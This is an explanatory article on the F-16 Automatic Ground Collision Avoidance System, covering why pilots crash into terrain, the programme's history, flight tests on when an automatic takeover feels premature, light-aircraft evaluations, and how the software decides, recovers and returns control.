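# The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as a model for machine takeover of lethal authority

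## Why fighter pilots fly into the ground, and what a machine takeover means

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is software on U.S. fighter jets that takes the controls when a jet is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot. The U.S. Air Force began installing it on the F-16 in September 2014. It is one of the few military systems in service that take authority from a human who has not asked them to.

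Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* tells, from the instructor's side, how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System saved an F-16 student pilot. In a turn of more than 8 g, or eight times normal gravity, the blood drained from the student's brain and he fainted. His jet dropped from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds. The instructor, Maj. Luke O'Sullivan, repeatedly radioed "recover" from his own cockpit but got no response. Less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground, the F-16 rolled upright and climbed away. O'Sullivan learned that the student had been unconscious and that the software had flown the recovery only when he watched the cockpit recording after the flight.

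Military aviators use the term controlled flight into terrain for the crash of a working aircraft into the ground or water because the pilot is unaware of the danger or unable to avoid it. Civil aviation defines the term a little differently. By the military definition, it would be the leading cause of fatal accidents in civil flying too, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version of the software. Distraction and poor visibility cause some of these crashes, but fainting and disorientation shaped Auto-GCAS most.

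### Fainting and disorientation

G-induced loss of consciousness is fainting under hard manoeuvring. The acceleration pushes blood towards the legs and abdomen, so less of it returns to the heart and the brain runs short of oxygen. Roughly 5 to 15 percent of aircrew reported at least one episode in the air force surveys collected in *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

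The length of a blackout matters more than its frequency, because a diving fighter leaves so little time. O'Sullivan's student had less than four seconds. *The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve* (Whinnery, Forster and Rogers, 2014) analysed 760 episodes of lost consciousness in human centrifuges, the rotating arms on which air forces train and test aircrew. The blackouts lasted 10.4 seconds on average and ranged from 1 to 38. Taking the load off faster shortened the average, but only to a little over 8 seconds. Even after waking, the pilot is not fit to fly at once, because confusion and slow responses can outlast the blackout.

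Spatial disorientation is a pilot's false sense of which way the aircraft is pointing or moving. A pilot above a sloping bank of cloud may take the cloud top for the horizon and fly with the wings tilted while feeling level. The pilot is awake but usually unaware of the error. Dixon, Clark and Endsley (2026), in *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, cite an estimate that in 85 percent of disorientation accidents the pilot never recognised the problem, or recognised it too late to correct the aircraft's attitude. They also cite two decades of U.S. Air Force data in which more than 60 percent of serious mishaps involving disorientation were fatal. The thirteen pilots they interviewed thought that an episode typically goes unnoticed for 1 to 15 seconds. That range is based on the memories of a small group, but its upper end is longer than many dives. Training helps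 pilots understand when disorientation is likely, yet the rate of accidents it causes has not trended downward in four decades.

Between 1992 and 2004, the U.S. Air Force recorded 34 F-16 mishaps of controlled flight into terrain, with 24 deaths (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*). Such crashes made up an estimated 26 percent of all F-16 losses but 75 percent of all F-16 fatalities (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). The ejection seat probably explains the gap. A pilot whose engine fails generally knows it and can eject, whereas an unconscious pilot is unable to eject and one who believes the jet is flying level sees no reason to.

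### Why warnings were not enough

Engineers repeatedly tried to prevent these crashes with alarms. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six manual warning systems before Auto-GCAS and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A fighter pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalled that the older equipment was usually late and prone to nuisance alarms and false commands to pull up. Pilots learned to ignore such alarms or switched them off.

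Terrain warnings have prevented a great many crashes across aviation. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, a case study of the Auto-GCAS engineers by Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2011), discusses the limits of these warnings. Some are false alarms. Warnings also can't help an unconscious pilot, and often can't help a disoriented one, because the pilot has to act on them. Even a pilot who hears the warning and is fit to respond may misread it or fly the escape badly.

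In 1995, a Boeing 757 airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, even though the crew began to climb as soon as the ground-proximity alarm sounded. They had extended the speed brakes during the descent and did not retract them. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

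Better sensors can reduce false alarms, but Niedober and colleagues identify a conflict that no sensor removes. Previous research had shown that even a pilot who is fully aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, while flight tests found that pilots regard anything more than about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment as too early. A warning that leaves enough time to react will therefore seem like a nuisance to the pilot. The engineers avoided this conflict by letting the software fly the recovery, which removed the human reaction time.

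There are two arguments for automating the manoeuvre. The first is that some pilots are incapacitated. The second, which applies even to healthy pilots, is that only a machine can delay the manoeuvre as long as pilots want and still miss the ground.

### Thirty years from test aircraft to fleet

Development began in 1984 on the AFTI/F-16, an Air Force research aircraft for testing new fighter technology. The first version covered only part of the jet's range of speeds and manoeuvres. It relied on a radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface below and so gives little warning of a ridge ahead. Between 1990 and 1992 the team added a digital terrain map, a stored model of ground elevations that a computer can compare with the aircraft's predicted path. For most of this period the system had no programme of its own and flew as a safety aid for other tests.

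By 1996 the Air Force's money for the work had run out, so the team sought partners abroad and Sweden joined. In 1997 the partners flew tests to find out when pilots consider an automatic recovery too early. A version for the full range of flight followed in 1998. FlightGlobal reported at the time that the joint programme could eliminate 95 percent of military accidents of this kind. In the version it described, the pilot chose a minimum height above the ground before the mission.

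The system did not then enter service. Shapiro writes that the Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s because of data about disorientation crashes. Niedober and colleagues list further demonstration flights in 2000 and 2001, so the halt probably applied to putting the system into service rather than to flying it. In 2003 Col. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme and found that the earlier analysis counted accidents but lacked the flying hours needed to turn them into rates. Once Mapes had the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

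His review coincided with pressure from the top of the Pentagon to reduce accidents. On 19 May 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the services to halve their mishaps within two years, as Elliott reported in *Rumsfeld*. In the previous fiscal year, 82 service members had died in aviation accidents and the military had lost 63 aircraft in mishaps. In March 2004 the Pentagon raised the goal to a 75 percent reduction by 2008, according to the DoD Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD Safety Program* (2008). This is why Niedober and colleagues give the ordered cut as 50 percent and Fabara gives it as 75 percent. Aviation met neither goal. *Pentagon Efforts Target Preventable Accident Reduction* (Andrews, 2009) reports that the most serious class of aviation accidents, those that kill someone or do more than $1 million of damage, fell by 45 percent between 2002 and 2009.

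The order gave Auto-GCAS a sponsor, which it had lacked. In 2005 and 2006 the Defense Safety Oversight Council, the Pentagon body responsible for reducing accidents, drew up a business case. The council found that ground warning systems had not changed the rate of these crashes, and that fighters could meet the reduction goal only with Auto-GCAS. Mapes calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. That is an advocate's estimate, but a software change was likely to cost far less than a fighter.

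The council contributed $2.5 million to start a new programme, which finished research and flight testing in 2010. Shapiro counts 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, while Fabara gives more than 2,000 recoveries. Integration into production F-16s took until 2014. The Air Force planned to equip about 640 aircraft and expected the system to save 14 jets, 10 lives and $530 million over the fleet's remaining life. Older F-16s had to wait because their flight control computers were analogue and had no software to modify.

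Two F-16 pilots died in the first months of the system's installation. Matthew LaCourse, a retired officer flying as a contractor, crashed into the Gulf of Mexico on 6 November 2014 after becoming disoriented during an intercept. Capt. William Dubois became disoriented on a landing approach in the Middle East on 1 December and hit the ground. Another pilot, who knew both men and was saved by the system that winter, wrote that fielding it earlier might have prevented both crashes.

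### Who starts the takeover

Engineers have terms for what happened in the student's cockpit. Inagaki uses "trading of control" for an arrangement in which responsibility for a task passes back and forth between human and computer, and considers who decides when it passes one of the most crucial questions in the field. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* uses the term "invocation authority" for the power to make that decision.

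A takeover is operator-invoked when the human asks the machine to take control, and system-invoked when the machine starts the shift by itself. Researchers draw a corresponding distinction between adaptable automation, where the operator changes the level of automation, and adaptive automation, where the system does. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a U.S. Army review, point out that invoking a takeover adds a task for a pilot who may already have too many. Hancock (2007), in *On the process of automation transition in multi-task human-machine systems*, tested four ways of switching automation on with 32 experienced pilots. These included system initiation and an intermediate form, "command by negation", in which the machine proceeds unless the pilot refuses.

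The F-16 has both a pilot-activated and a fully automatic recovery system. With the Pilot Activated Recovery System, a pilot who feels disoriented can start an automatic recovery by hand. Auto-GCAS makes similar inputs to the flight controls but needs no pilot to start it, as The Aviationist's *F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2015) explains. The pilot-activated system can help only a pilot who knows that something is wrong. An unconscious pilot cannot engage it, and if the 85 percent estimate is even roughly right, most pilots in fatal trouble from disorientation would never engage it in time.

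Vogl and colleagues mostly have in mind adaptive systems that respond to the operator's workload or physiology. Auto-GCAS uses a much simpler trigger, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and does not assess whether the pilot is awake, confused or slow to react.

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale that is commonly used to describe how much a machine does without its operator. The simplified form that Inagaki reproduces is as follows.

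| Level | The computer's part |
|---|---|
| 1 | None; the human does everything |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one action |
| 5 | Carries out that action if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the human |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to tell the human |
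| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

The collision-avoidance equipment on airliners tells pilots to climb or descend but cannot move the controls, and Inagaki places it at level 4. Auto-GCAS belongs at level 7. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 of its engineers for the highest level of automation they would accept in it, and 80 percent chose level 7. One could argue for level 6, because chevrons converge on the pilot's display before the recovery begins and the pilot can override it. But the pilot may be unconscious, so the design cannot depend on a veto, and the recovery goes ahead without one.

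The scale measures how a decision is divided between human and machine, whatever the decision is about, so level 7 could describe a jet that pulls up or a missile battery that fires. Firing the missile involves lethal authority, the power to decide to use a weapon against a particular target. Some of the conditions that justify the takeover in the F-16 also occur in war, where an operator may be unconscious, out of contact or too slow. It is harder to say whether they justify a machine takeover there too. Auto-GCAS might be a template for machines that take over lethal authority, a template only for machines that can stop or divert an attack, or a contrast that shows how much a decision to kill differs from a decision to pull up an aircraft.

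## The flight tests that measured when a takeover comes too early

Auto-GCAS does not wait for a pilot's consent, so its engineers had to find out beforehand when pilots would accept a takeover. They measured this in the U.S. and Swedish test flights of 1997. The system must take over early enough to save the pilot, but a takeover that the pilot judges needless or premature is a nuisance activation. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, showed how to apply what was then the only criterion for telling a valid warning from a nuisance.

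*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) ranks preventing nuisances above the recovery itself. Pilots who find Auto-GCAS a nuisance can switch it off, as they did with the older alarms, and then they lose its protection.

### The 1997 experiment

The partners included the Swedish defence procurement agency FMV, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, and Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16. In *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program*, Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (1998) name two fighters that might carry the system, the F-16 and Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen. A criterion that fitted only one of them would have been of limited use.

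The test pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions, including a range of dive and bank angles, and started a recovery by hand when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated how anxious they had been at that moment. The engineers used the ratings to identify runs in which a pilot had started the recovery sooner or later than intended.

The 2011 paper also describes using the Pilot Activated Recovery System to develop nuisance criteria. With that system, the pilot chooses only when to start the manoeuvre, and the computer flies it. If the 1997 pilots recovered this way, differences in their skill at flying the pull-up would not have affected the measurement.

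Niedober and colleagues describe the procedure but don't give the number of pilots, runs or test conditions. More than 40 pilots evaluated collision avoidance on the AFTI/F-16 over 22 years, so the 1997 group was probably a few dozen at most. It would also help to know how much the pilots differed, because with an average comfort limit, the takeover would feel too early to many of them.

The tests produced two conditions for an acceptable takeover. It must be aggressive, meaning it uses much of the manoeuvring ability the aircraft has at that moment. It must also be timely, meaning it starts no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last point at which an aggressive recovery would still miss the ground.

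The two conditions depend on each other. A gentle recovery needs more room, so it has to start earlier, and a pilot who knows that the jet can pull harder will see no reason to start yet. According to Niedober and colleagues, pilots have a mental model of what their aircraft can do. They look at the terrain ahead, pick the best way out and estimate how long they can wait. They then add a safety margin, which grows when they are less sure of the situation, for instance in turbulence, in poor visibility or when the aircraft's attitude is changing fast.

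The engineers designed the automatic recovery, or fly-up, to match, settling on a quick roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. They used further flights and pilots' comments to check that it was aggressive enough for the F-16.

### Why time worked where height had failed

Earlier efforts had defined "too early" by height above the ground. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that an F-16 is diving at about 490 knots towards level ground and that its pull-up follows a circular arc. The height it loses before it levels out is roughly

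h = V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

where V is the speed, γ the angle of the dive, g the acceleration of gravity and n the strength of the pull, here 5. The formula ignores the roll and the time the pull takes to build up, so a real jet would need somewhat more room.

| | 10-degree dive | 45-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of descent | 140 feet per second | 580 feet per second |
| Height lost in the pull-up | 80 feet | 1,530 feet |
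| Height 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment | 290 feet | 2,400 feet |

No single trigger height suits both the shallow dive and the steep one. A system that took over at 500 feet would act 3 seconds before the last possible moment in the shallow dive, twice as early as pilots accept, and about 1,000 feet too late in the steep dive. Raising the trigger to 1,650 feet would save the jet in the steep dive with 0.2 seconds to spare, but the system would then take the controls 11 seconds early in the shallow one.

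The time left before a recovery must begin already accounts for speed and dive angle. It also accounts for the aircraft, because the calculation starts from the hardest reasonable recovery each aircraft can fly. Niedober and colleagues therefore conclude that the 1.5-second limit is the same for every aircraft type.

The F-22 programme still used a height trigger. It adopted the automatic recovery manoeuvres but replaced the terrain scanning with a preset altitude, Air Force Magazine reported. This is simpler to build, but a fixed altitude has to be either so low that the system acts too late in some steep dives or so high that it interrupts some shallow ones.

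### How the engineers spent 1.5 seconds

In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) define the nuisance budget as the time between when a takeover stops seeming premature to the pilot and when the aircraft's best recovery would only just clear the ground. The budget is about 1.5 seconds.

The system cannot safely wait until the end of the 1.5 seconds because its terrain map is imperfect, its sensors place the jet over that map with some error, and its model predicts the recovery only approximately. The engineers allowed for each error by starting the recovery earlier. All the allowances together had to fit within the 1.5 seconds, so pilots' tolerance for an early takeover determined how inaccurate the system could be.

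The same map error uses up more time in a shallow dive than in a steep one. If the map might be wrong by 100 feet, the recovery has to start 100 feet higher. That takes less than 0.2 seconds of the budget in the 45-degree dive above, but 0.7 seconds, nearly half the budget, in the 10-degree dive.

Published accounts disagree about what the 1.5-second figure means. Koltai, Ho and colleagues write in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (2014) that the system starts its recovery when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground. Niedober and colleagues treat 1.5 seconds as the earliest acceptable moment for a takeover. Amy Burns, the programme's manager, told Air Force Magazine that pilots do not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, and that her team designed the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain.

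Burns's two figures probably both measure the time left before a recovery has to start, despite the word "impact". In the 45-degree dive, a jet at the last recoverable moment is still 2.6 seconds from hitting the ground on a straight path. Her 1.5 seconds would not make sense as the time to impact, because by then the jet could not be saved.

On that reading, the accounts are consistent. The acceptable period starts 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, and the F-16 system is designed to act 0.25 to 0.8 seconds before that moment. Koltai and colleagues appear to present the design's outer limit as the usual trigger point, and they too call it a "budget". Lyons and colleagues at one point equate the maximum acceptable time with the moment when the recovery just misses the ground. That would leave no budget and contradicts their own definition, so they probably omitted the 1.5 seconds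 from that sentence by mistake.

By Burns's figures, the takeover comes in the later part of the acceptable period. It happens at least 0.7 seconds after the point where a pilot would no longer find it premature, but as little as 0.25 seconds before it would be too late to work. This timing is consistent with ranking nuisance prevention above recovery.

Air Force flight testers use a similar measure to plan risky dives. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that testers treat a margin of more than 8 seconds as routine and one below 2.5 seconds as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a well-tested, trusted automatic recovery system. The agreement with the 1997 figure is encouraging but weak confirmation, because nobody has validated these thresholds statistically and they come from much the same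 community of test pilots.

### How far the result reaches

The tests measured whether pilots felt that a takeover came too early, which is a reasonable way to study annoyance. Pilots must be alert to feel this, so the measure doesn't apply to a pilot who has fainted. The tests also could not show which timing would save the most lives. They did record when pilots chose to start a recovery themselves, and the engineers inferred that the same pilots would tolerate a machine starting one at that moment.

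Later interviews support the inference. Koltai and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said that Auto-GCAS does not act sooner than they would. All of them had flown the system, and they had typically worked with it for two and a half years. The researchers recruited them with help from contacts inside the test organisations. The pilots were well placed to judge the timing, but they were hardly a neutral sample.

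The pilots' expertise could bias the result in either direction. Test pilots who fly at a hillside deliberately and with full attention probably go closer than an average squadron pilot would. A limit based on their flights would then be late enough for most other pilots, but it could be too early for one who goes closer still, perhaps while pressing a low attack on a target. The gap between 1.5 and 0.8 seconds gives such pilots some margin, but the 1997 flights did not test pilots under the pressure of combat.

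The claim that one time limit suits all aircraft is the least secure part of the result. It rests on an argument about mental models and on flights in a single F-16. Many aircraft cannot recover like a fighter. Burns pointed out that a heavily loaded C-130 transport might do better to turn away from a mountain than to climb over it. Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, flight-tested a design with several escape paths for such aircraft. Small private aeroplanes differ even more from the F-16, and the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored two evaluations of ground collision avoidance for them.

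### The light-aircraft evaluations

Both evaluations used NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, software whose collision-avoidance module was developed from the fighter programme. Certified autopilots on light aircraft generally pull less than 2 g, so the software cannot rely on a hard climb. It continually predicts three escapes, which are a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right. As the aircraft nears the terrain, these options fail one by one, and the software takes over only when the last is about to fail.

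LeClair and colleagues installed the software in a research aircraft with a commercial autopilot and automatic throttle and tested it on 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours. When they recreated real crashes, the system avoided the terrain. They found few nuisance activations in cruise, near airports and at 500 feet above the ground, but the flights exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

LeClair and colleagues' results qualify both of the 1997 conditions. When the system had several escape routes to choose from, a recovery could apparently be much gentler than the fighter work had suggested and still cause few nuisances. They also judged takeovers with 4 to 10 seconds to spare acceptable for a civilian pilot who is disoriented and unaware of the danger. That is far more than 1.5 seconds, but the 1997 tests showed when alert pilots who knew exactly where the ground was would object, while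 LeClair and colleagues asked when an unaware pilot is already in enough danger to justify a takeover. Software that cannot detect whether a pilot is aware of the danger has to use the same timing in both cases.

They proposed limits on nuisance activations for certification. In cruise at 1,000 feet or more above mountainous terrain, the goal is no more than one per 1,000 flight hours. For continuous flight through mountains at the lowest clearance that the terrain-warning standard for small aircraft allows, the ceiling is one per 10 hours. Their own flights were too few to test the stricter limit. Even 61.3 hours without a nuisance activation would have shown only that the true rate was probably below about one per 20 hours.

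For *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a University of Tulsa evaluation for the FAA, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 random situations with a Cessna 172, a common four-seat training aircraft. The system prevented a crash in 98.45 percent of them. The rate for left-turn escapes was slightly lower than for the others, at 96.61 percent, because the software predicted left turns less accurately. Many of the failures occurred close to stalling speed in very mountainous terrain, where few escapes would work.

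To measure nuisance takeovers, researchers used position broadcasts from real Cessna 172 flights around Van Nuys airport in California to calculate when the software would have taken over. The records covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours between January and April 2021. The software would have taken over at least once in 34.05 percent of the segments and 6,757 times in all, or about twice per flight hour.

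Most of these activations came near runways. Pilots practising touch-and-go landings, in which they land and immediately take off again, descend towards the ground many times in one flight. The software ignores threats inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In the March data this cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819, but many of the remaining ones happened just outside the rectangles. A false takeover there could be dangerous because the aircraft is low and slow.

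The 34 percent figure overstates the problem somewhat. The broadcasts arrive at most once a second and do not include the angle of bank, which Hook and colleagues had to estimate, and their model ignored wind. A few activations came from false altitude readings, and some were justified, as when a pilot practised emergency landings away from any runway. Even so, the software also acted earlier than it had to in the simulations, where most takeovers began with a comfortable gap between the aircraft and the terrain.

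LeClair and colleagues may have seen fewer nuisances because they flew a different version of the software, and because professional testers on planned flights behave differently from students circling an airport. The Tulsa data are the better guide to everyday flying. The protection rate and the nuisance rate are probably both high because the system acts early, so it misses few crashes but interrupts many safe landings.

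### Freedom from nuisance as an equation

Some recent work turns the two conditions from 1997 into mathematics. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, adopt a definition from earlier research on optimal control. A recovery is free of nuisance if it meets two requirements:

1. The smallest distance between the aircraft's height and the terrain during the recovery equals a chosen safety buffer: min |h_aircraft(t) − h_terrain(t)| = h_buffer.
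2. At least one control input, such as the pitch command, stays at its permitted maximum or minimum until the aircraft reaches its closest point to the ground.

The first requirement corresponds to "timely" and the second to "aggressive". Under the first, the recovery started too soon if the aircraft clears the buffer with room to spare, and too late if it enters the buffer.

Most earlier designs meet these requirements by repeatedly predicting the path of a recovery, as the F-16 system does. Altunkaya and Özkol use a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that keeps a system inside a set of safe states and needs only the current state to do so. Let b be the aircraft's height above the buffer, so that the aircraft is safe while b is zero or more. In simplified form, the rule is

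b″ + k₁b′ + k₀b ≥ 0

where b′ is the rate at which that height changes and b″ its acceleration. In a dive b′ is negative, and the left side shrinks as the ground approaches. As long as the pilot's commands satisfy the inequality, the pilot flies freely. When they would break it, the software changes them just enough to restore it.

The constants k₀ and k₁ determine how late and how sharply the software intervenes. Fixed values would suit some dives but cause nuisance takeovers in others, the same problem the height trigger had. So Altunkaya and Özkol vary the rule with the aircraft's pitch, bank and airspeed, using settings optimised in advance to meet the two requirements. A second set of rules keeps the recovery from stalling or overstressing the aircraft.

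In simulations with a detailed model of an F-16, the design avoided the ground in 849 of 850 random dives. Altunkaya and Özkol report no nuisance activations, but they tested no pilots and counted an activation as a nuisance only if it breached the definition. A recovery can satisfy the definition and still annoy a pilot if the buffer is too large. In the 10-degree dive described earlier, a buffer of 300 feet would start the takeover about 2 seconds sooner. Under the equation, that recovery would still count as nuisance-free, although it would start earlier than the pilots in 1997 were willing to accept.

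## How the F-16 system decides, takes over and hands back

Sparing pilots needless takeovers is only the second of three requirements that Auto-GCAS has to meet. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, lists them in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Mark Skoog managed the project at NASA, which developed the system with the Air Force and Lockheed Martin. The order came out of 22 years of trials on the AFTI/F-16, during which the software flew more than 2,500 automatic recoveries and, in 1995, saved the test aircraft.

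### Why preventing crashes comes last

The first requirement permits a takeover only when there is reasonable certainty that taking over will not make the situation worse. Without that certainty, the software must not intervene, even if the jet then hits the ground.

There is a good case for this order. A fighter is in no danger of hitting the ground for nearly all of its flying time, so a fault that set off fly-ups at random would almost always affect a pilot who was flying safely. If the system fails to prevent a crash, the pilot is no worse off than in a jet without it, though this argument weakens if pilots fly lower because they expect the software to save them.

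LeClair and colleagues propose a way to distinguish harm from nuisance in civil aircraft. A premature takeover is a nuisance if the pilot could safely let it continue. If it would become dangerous unless the pilot intervened, it breaks the first requirement, however rarely it happens.

The design implements "do no harm" mostly by checking data. In the FAA VAIL Project's civil version, for example, the software inhibits itself if it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude. The fly-up begins with a roll to wings level, so if a faulty sensor showed an upright jet as inverted, the roll would turn it upside down and the 5 g pull would drive it into the ground. In the F-16 design that Skoog describes, the software checks the integrity of its information before it commands a recovery and again before it carries one out.

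A system that stands down can leave a crew unprotected. Gahan recounts the loss of a Norwegian C-130J transport that hit Kebnekaise, a mountain in northern Sweden, 150 feet below the ridge line with five people aboard. The aircraft had a terrain warning system, but its database held no elevations north of 60 degrees latitude, where the crew was flying. Gahan argues that a working Auto-GCAS could easily have avoided the mountain, but that is true only if the system had elevation data for the area. With the same gap in its data, a system that puts "do no harm" first would not have intervened.

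Doubt about the data is different from doubt about whether a recovery will work. LeClair and colleagues want a civil system to attempt a recovery even when speed, bank or pitch is outside the autopilot's normal limits and success is less likely. If the data are sound and the aircraft is otherwise certain to crash, a failed attempt does very little additional harm.

### From terrain map to trigger

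Auto-GCAS adds no sensors to the F-16. The pilot loads a digital terrain map before take-off, and in flight the software uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the jet on it, as the programme's manager, Amy Burns, told Air Force Magazine.

Such a map is a grid of measured heights, called posts. In common military grades, the posts are about 90 or 30 metres apart. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests*, describes the main modern source, a radar survey that a space shuttle flew in 2000. Its heights are accurate to about 9 metres, with the largest errors over steep ground. Over forest, the radar often measured the treetops instead of the ground, an error on the safe side. Older maps, pieced together from many sources over decades, could be wrong by hundreds of feet.

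The software then predicts a path, but not the one the jet is on. It computes where the jet would go if a fly-up began now. A pilot can therefore dive straight at a mountain without setting off a takeover, as long as the predicted recovery still clears it. Skoog divides the prediction into three phases:

- During a short delay, the jet continues its present motion.
- It then rolls to wings level and pulls 5 g.
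- After the pull, it climbs away in a straight line.

The prediction accounts for the jet's weight, stores and available thrust. According to Gahan, the developers used a simplified model of the aircraft and tuned it until its paths came close to those of a full simulation. They added half a second of delay to cover the simpler model's errors.

Next the software searches the map for ground in the jet's way. The shape of the search area depends on whether the jet is flying level, turning or diving. The software sorts the posts in that area into bands by distance from the jet and keeps only the highest post in each band. This reduces the three-dimensional landscape to a single outline, like the silhouette of a mountain range.

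Keeping the highest post in each distance band is cautious because it treats a peak to one side of the jet's track as if it stood directly ahead. It can also cause nuisance activations. Gahan points out that a gap between two peaks may be safe to fly through but disappears from the outline because the peaks fill the same distance band.

The decision itself is a comparison of two curves. Let r(x) be the height of the predicted recovery at a distance x ahead of the jet, p(x) the height of the terrain outline there, and b a safety buffer. The software takes over as soon as

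min [r(x) − p(x)] ≤ b

where the minimum is over all distances ahead. Fabara describes the trigger as the instant at which the predicted path touches the terrain profile. After 2010 the engineers adjusted the predictions, the recoveries and the altitude buffers to protect the jet in more situations and reduce nuisance activations.

The comparison can leave out the pilot's condition and intentions because the software acts so late. Whether the pilot has fainted, has misjudged the dive or is about to pull up, there is almost no time left to do anything but recover from the dive.

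### The fly-up and the return of control

The autopilot holds a 5 g pull until the jet reaches a climb angle that clears the terrain. An F-16 can pull considerably harder, but Gahan explains that the engineers limited the pull to 5 g because the pilot may already have fainted under acceleration. A conscious pilot can add to the pull, and the first pilot the system saved reached 7 g.

The software cannot move the throttle. The Aviationist explains that if the engine is at idle when the fly-up starts, the jet soon loses speed and with it the ability to manoeuvre, while in other dives the best recovery would require less power. The system can only notify the pilot, which does not help if the pilot has fainted.

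Once the jet is clear of the terrain, the autopilot returns control to the pilot. If the pilot is still unconscious, nobody is flying the climbing aircraft. This could happen, since blackouts in centrifuge tests lasted up to 38 seconds. However, the system keeps comparing the two curves, so a second dive should trigger a second fly-up.

LeClair and colleagues list other ways to end a takeover in light aircraft. The autopilot could stay on until the pilot disconnects it, or it could return to its previous state. Leaving it on seems safer for a pilot who has passed out, while the F-16's immediate release suits a pilot who was alert all along and wants to continue the mission.

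### A worked dive

As a simplified example of how much height the sequence needs, suppose an F-16 is flying at 270 metres per second (about 525 knots) in a 45-degree dive towards flat ground. It is descending at 270 × sin 45°, or about 190 metres per second.

The roll to wings level takes one second, during which the jet loses about 190 metres.

For the 5 g pull that follows, the circular-arc formula used earlier for the trigger heights gives a loss of

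h = 270²(1 − cos 45°) / (9.8 × 4) ≈ 545 metres

The roll and the pull together use up 735 metres, or about 2,400 feet. The 1.5-second allowance from the 1997 flights adds about 285 metres. The table also shows when Burns's team designed the system to act, 0.25 to 0.8 seconds before the last possible moment, and when the cockpit symbols appear, 5 seconds before a takeover.

| Event | Height above the ground |
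|---|---|
| Warning symbols appear | 1,740 to 1,840 metres |
| A takeover stops seeming premature | 1,020 metres |
| The software takes over | 780 to 890 metres |
| Last moment at which a fly-up still works | 735 metres |

At the last moment when a takeover can prevent a crash, the jet is almost 4 seconds from hitting the ground on its dive path. The fly-up takes more than 6 seconds, including about 5.4 seconds for the pull. The takeover that engineers describe as last-second happens while the jet is more than 700 metres up.

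The arithmetic is rough in two ways that partly cancel out. Gravity opposes the pull less in a steep dive than in level flight, and an exact calculation at constant speed puts the height lost in the pull at 525 metres instead of 545. But the load also takes time to reach 5 g. It built up at 4 g per second on the flight that The Aviationist reported, which would add about 90 metres to the height lost. With both corrections, the last possible moment comes at about 800 metres.

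The example also shows why the engineers care so much about data quality. If the software used a dive angle of 40 degrees instead of the actual 45, it would underestimate the height needed to recover by about 125 metres. The jet covers that height in two-thirds of a second, so the error could use up most of the safety margin of 0.25 to 0.8 seconds, or exceed it. A pilot who joined the recovery and pulled 7 g would reduce the height needed by about 180 metres.

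### What the pilot sees and can do

Five seconds before a takeover, two chevrons appear at the left and right of the head-up display, the transparent screen through which the pilot looks ahead. They move towards each other and meet in an X when the fly-up begins. The system also gives an audible warning. Lyons and colleagues say the chevrons let the pilot anticipate the takeover, although the chevrons could also tempt some pilots to fly closer to the ground.

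The chevrons show how much time is left before the fly-up, and a pilot on an attack run can keep using that time. Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for fighters, describes this stage as a prompt to evade, with the system taking over only if the pilot does nothing. A pilot who pulls up in time does avoid the fly-up, but the chevrons are not an instruction to pull up.

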